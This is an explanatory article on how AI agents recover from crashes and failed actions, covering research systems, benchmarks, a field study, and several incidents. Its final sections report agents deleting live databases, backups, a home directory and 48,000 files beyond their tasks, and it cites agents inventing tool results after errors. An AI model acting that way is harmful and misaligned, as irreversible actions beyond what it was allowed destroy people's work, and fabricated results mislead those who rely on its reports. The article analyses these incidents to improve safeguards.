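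The researchers compared RAC with a plain agent, an agent whose prompt explained how to recover, and the system from *SagaLLM* (2025), which plans the whole task, including its compensations, before starting and makes a new plan if something unexpected happens. The three most useful tests involved failures that the task description didn't mention. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the numbers of successes in three runs were:

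| Task | Plain agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Book three flights when the third booking always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

On the last task, success meant cancelling the first two flights. When the researchers repeated it with the more capable GPT-5.4, all four methods failed in all three runs. On the permanent machine failures, GPT-5.4 succeeded every time, even as a plain agent. Three runs are too few to say much about either result, since a method that works half the time has a 12.5% chance of failing three times in a row. The paper also gives two different results for RAC on another task with the same model, three successes out of three in one place and one out of three in another.

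The difference in efficiency is clearer. On one planning task where RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded every time, SagaLLM used about 250,000 tokens and RAC about 10,000. In an extra test without limits, SagaLLM went through ten rounds of replanning and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. With real bookings, each compensation could have been a cancellation with a fee. Perera and colleagues couldn't get SagaLLM's published code to run and had to modify it, so the original version might have done better.

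An agent can also have a high success rate while completing few tasks. On customer-service tasks for a telecoms company, SagaLLM had a 100% success rate but completed only 2% of the tasks, because the benchmark also counts handing the customer to a person as a success. RAC scored 99% on both measures. The completion rate is more useful to a company that wants fewer calls to its staff.

The bank should change one of RAC's defaults. If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects, which is true of looking up a balance but not of sending an email. It would be safer to treat an unfamiliar tool as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi do in their classification.

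### Restoring an agent's files and programs

Coding agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and running programs. After a crash, the harness can reload the conversation, but packages the agent installed or a database server it started may be gone.

Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, measured how much this matters. They took 50 command-line tasks that an agent could complete, crashed each run once at a random point and tried different ways of resuming it. When they replayed the agent's recorded actions after the crash, 6% of tasks succeeded with only the conversation restored and 48% with the files restored as well. With a live model, the figures were 28% and 34%. A live model can detect and repair what is missing, but its repairs can also take the run further off course.

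Crab tracks which files and programs the agent changes in each turn. It saves only what a later restore will need, mostly while the agent is waiting for its model to respond. More than 75% of turns changed nothing that needed saving. In the main tests, Crab restored the right state every time, compared with 8% to 13% for methods that saved only the conversation and 28% to 42% for those that also saved files. With one crash per task, runs took at most 1.9% longer than runs without a crash. Saving everything after every turn is also reliable, but with 96 sandboxes on one computer it made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long.

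*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for restoring an agent's sandbox quickly. An average of 12.2% of a sandbox's memory and about 0.005% of its files changed between two steps, so DeltaBox records only the changes. It restored a sandbox in 1.86 milliseconds on average, compared with 425 milliseconds for E2B, an existing sandbox system. This speed is valuable when an agent tries one solution, goes back and tries another, which happened about 28 times per task in these tests. Someone who restores a project once after an accident wouldn't notice the difference. The tests didn't measure how often restoring a sandbox rescued a failed task.

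Neither system can undo anything outside the sandbox. Even a correct restore may bring back files that invalidate earlier security checks, so the harness should repeat those checks before the agent continues.

### When the agent doesn't know what happened

A crash can also leave an agent unsure whether an external action took place. Unique refund numbers prevent a double payment, but a restarted agent still doesn't know whether the customer has the money. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this difference. (An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.)

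Xu recorded 96 model responses and replayed the actions they proposed in a test system that could add an alert, update a ticket or change the status of a case. Xu crashed the software at chosen points and compared what had happened with what the software had recorded. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, three simple set-ups each duplicated the action 117 times, while the full system never duplicated it.

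Xu then switched off the step in which the restarted software checks the target system to find out what happened. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the software couldn't determine whether the action had taken place. The bank's payment system therefore needs a way to look up a refund by its number as well as a rule against paying it twice.

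With these checks, the full system handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. The trials didn't call a model, so an agent that spends several seconds waiting for each model response would probably slow down much less. The full system also didn't mark an action as finished without a record of it. When Xu caused writes of those records to fail, 75 of 100 trials ended without a settled outcome.

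*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tests how agents themselves respond to faults. The benchmark has 20 simulated tasks, such as booking a flight or closing a support ticket, and makes tools time out, refuse requests that come too quickly or return incomplete data. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%). A more complex one, which reflects on its failures before trying again, recovered from 35 of 52 (67%), though chance could explain the difference. In separate tests, agents completed 79 of 80 runs when the only faults were timeouts, but 75 of 80 when tools refused requests that came too quickly, partly because some agents gave up instead of waiting.

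The models in these tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may recover more often. But *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which injects wrong content, delays and badly formatted responses, concludes that greater scale does not make models fault-tolerant.

Most of Gupta's recoveries also depended on the agent getting an error message. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) points out that the agent gets no error when a tool silently truncates its output. Even after a clear error, agents sometimes invented a result. If the bank's payment-history tool returns only the first 100 of 140 payments, the agent may judge the customer on incomplete evidence. The tool could also return the total number of payments, so the harness can stop the run when the counts don't match.

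### Recovery in everyday use

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* covers 26 coding harnesses, 12 other systems for running long-lived agents, and 12 research systems, including Atomix and RAC. For each system, it searched public sources for evidence on eight recovery mechanisms. Among the 38 non-research systems, it found 128 cases in which an identifiable user had relied on a mechanism in real work. The run recovered fully in 19 cases, recovered partially in 54, and failed to recover in 45. The outcome was unclear in the other ten.

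| Mechanism | Cases | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rolling back the agent's own changes | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs that help a person repair the run | 25 | 7 |
| Retries, sandboxes and validation checks | 39 | 3 |
| Compensation for external effects | 0 | – |

Some sessions resumed only after the user deleted leftover lock files, and others resumed without their settings. A user of the coding tool Aider ran its undo command to remove a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted work too. The revert command in another tool, Kilo Code, undid the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents. Both commands worked as designed but didn't do quite what their users needed.

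The figure of 26 out of 27 does not measure how often checkpoints fail, because for 98 of the 128 cases the only evidence from users was GitHub issues, where people mostly go to report problems. Suppose users resume from a checkpoint 10,000 times and it works 99% of the time. If they report half of the 100 failures but only one in 1,000 of the successes, there will be 50 public reports of failure and about 10 of success, and checkpoints will appear to work only 17% of the time. The study also counts at most one case for each mechanism in each system, however often people use it.

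Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, first graded the evidence separately and gave the same grade for 298 of the 400 combinations of system and mechanism. Model-based agents then settled the disagreements. The study's author, Hapuarachchi, checked every final grade and outcome, but no second person did. Hapuarachchi also co-authored RAC, but RAC's grades don't affect the counts above.

The differences between mechanisms are harder to explain by reporting bias alone, because the evidence for all of them comes from similar sources. None of the 25 cases involving logs was a complete failure, while 13 of the 27 checkpoint cases were. But the standard for success is lower for logs, which only have to help a person find and repair the damage, while a checkpoint has to restore the run itself.

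None of the 38 systems could compensate for an agent's external effects. This is probably the most reliable finding, since it depends on what the products offer and not on who complained. Langflow and Letta could undo only some of their own changes when a later step failed. The systems relied instead on approvals and sandboxes to prevent harm, and on restoring local files. Research on agents that keep information between tasks has a similar gap. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works and found more attention to storing and retrieving that information than to recovering it after something goes wrong.

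### Accidents with live data

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car-rental companies. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging (testing) environment. According to the AI Incident Database, it used an access token with broad permissions to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume contained the live database, and Railway's system also deleted the volume's backups. Tom's Hardware reported that the deletion took nine seconds (*Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*).

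In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, blamed Cursor and Railway as well as the agent. Railway's replies at first suggested that it couldn't recover the data, but it kept separate disaster backups. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane.

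A token that worked only in the staging environment would have prevented the deletion. Crane wanted providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to a person. This would probably have helped too, if the person read the message carefully. Restoring the agent's own checkpoint would not have brought back the database, because it was on another company's servers.

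Tom's Hardware reported that Railway has since broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. This change is especially useful because it makes an otherwise irreversible action reversible during that time. Only Railway could make it, since PocketOS couldn't have written a compensating action for the deletion unless Railway offered a way to undelete a volume.

Less is known about the loss of a television series in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* says that an AI agent with access to the production server wiped the finished season, erasing months of work. The backups failed. If the agent only needed to read the finished episodes, read-only access would have protected them. Otherwise, the best safeguard would have been a recent copy that the agent couldn't reach and that somebody had already tried to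 restore. PocketOS got its data back because Railway had such a copy.

Even a working backup may not restore all the data. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups recovered only part of the data. If a company makes a backup at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the database at 4 p.m., the backup will lack the last 14 hours of work. Separate passwords for the test and live databases would have prevented the July deletion, as a narrower token would have at PocketOS.

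An agent's attempt to recover can do more damage than the original error. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary copy during a routine backup and deleted it while trying to undo an earlier mistake, according to Tom's Hardware (*Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*). A sandbox without access to the home directory would have prevented the loss. Giving the agent a command for restoring a snapshot would also have been safer than leaving it to improvise with delete commands. In case studies with Crab, agents that had such a command finished up to 29% sooner.

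People usually can't stop these accidents once they have begun. In September 2026, a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*). A delete tool that required a person's approval after a set number of files, such as 50, would have stopped the agent almost immediately.

### Why benchmarks and field reports differ

The benchmarks and the field reports mostly concern different systems. For 11 of the 12 research systems it covers, *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* found evidence only from benchmarks or demonstrations, and no public report of anyone using them for real work. The field reports mainly concern simpler mechanisms that no research team had tested in this way, so they don't contradict Atomix's or Crab's results.

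The faults in benchmarks also differ from those reported in use. In a benchmark, researchers crash a program or make a tool return an error, which gives the recovery system a clear signal to start. At PocketOS, Railway's system carried out the agent's deletion request without an error, so a program that starts compensating after an error would not have started. Someone first had to notice that the agent had done the wrong thing, and by then the backups were gone. RAC lets developers add a check for actions that succeed technically but are mistakes. How well the check works depends on how well its prompt describes those mistakes, and it runs only after the action.

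Researchers also decide in advance what a system has to restore. Crab's tests involved one agent in a sandbox that contained everything it needed. In ordinary use, the state to be restored may include a person's unsaved edits, a helper agent's changes and a database at another company. Aider's undo command would probably have passed a test in which only the agent edited the files. A better test would have a simulated user edit the same file and count any restore that deleted the user's work as a failure.

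Recovery also depends on correct configuration. The Atomix tests used correct labels for the tools that sent emails, except when they included a deliberate mistake to measure its effect. A company with hundreds of tools will probably mislabel some by accident. Several of the agents that destroyed data had more access than their tasks required, and a recovery system can protect against this only if every tool call goes through it.

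Harness makers could calculate how often undo and resume succeed in actual use if their harnesses recorded each use of these commands and whether the user continued working normally afterwards. The study found that makers seldom publish such measurements.
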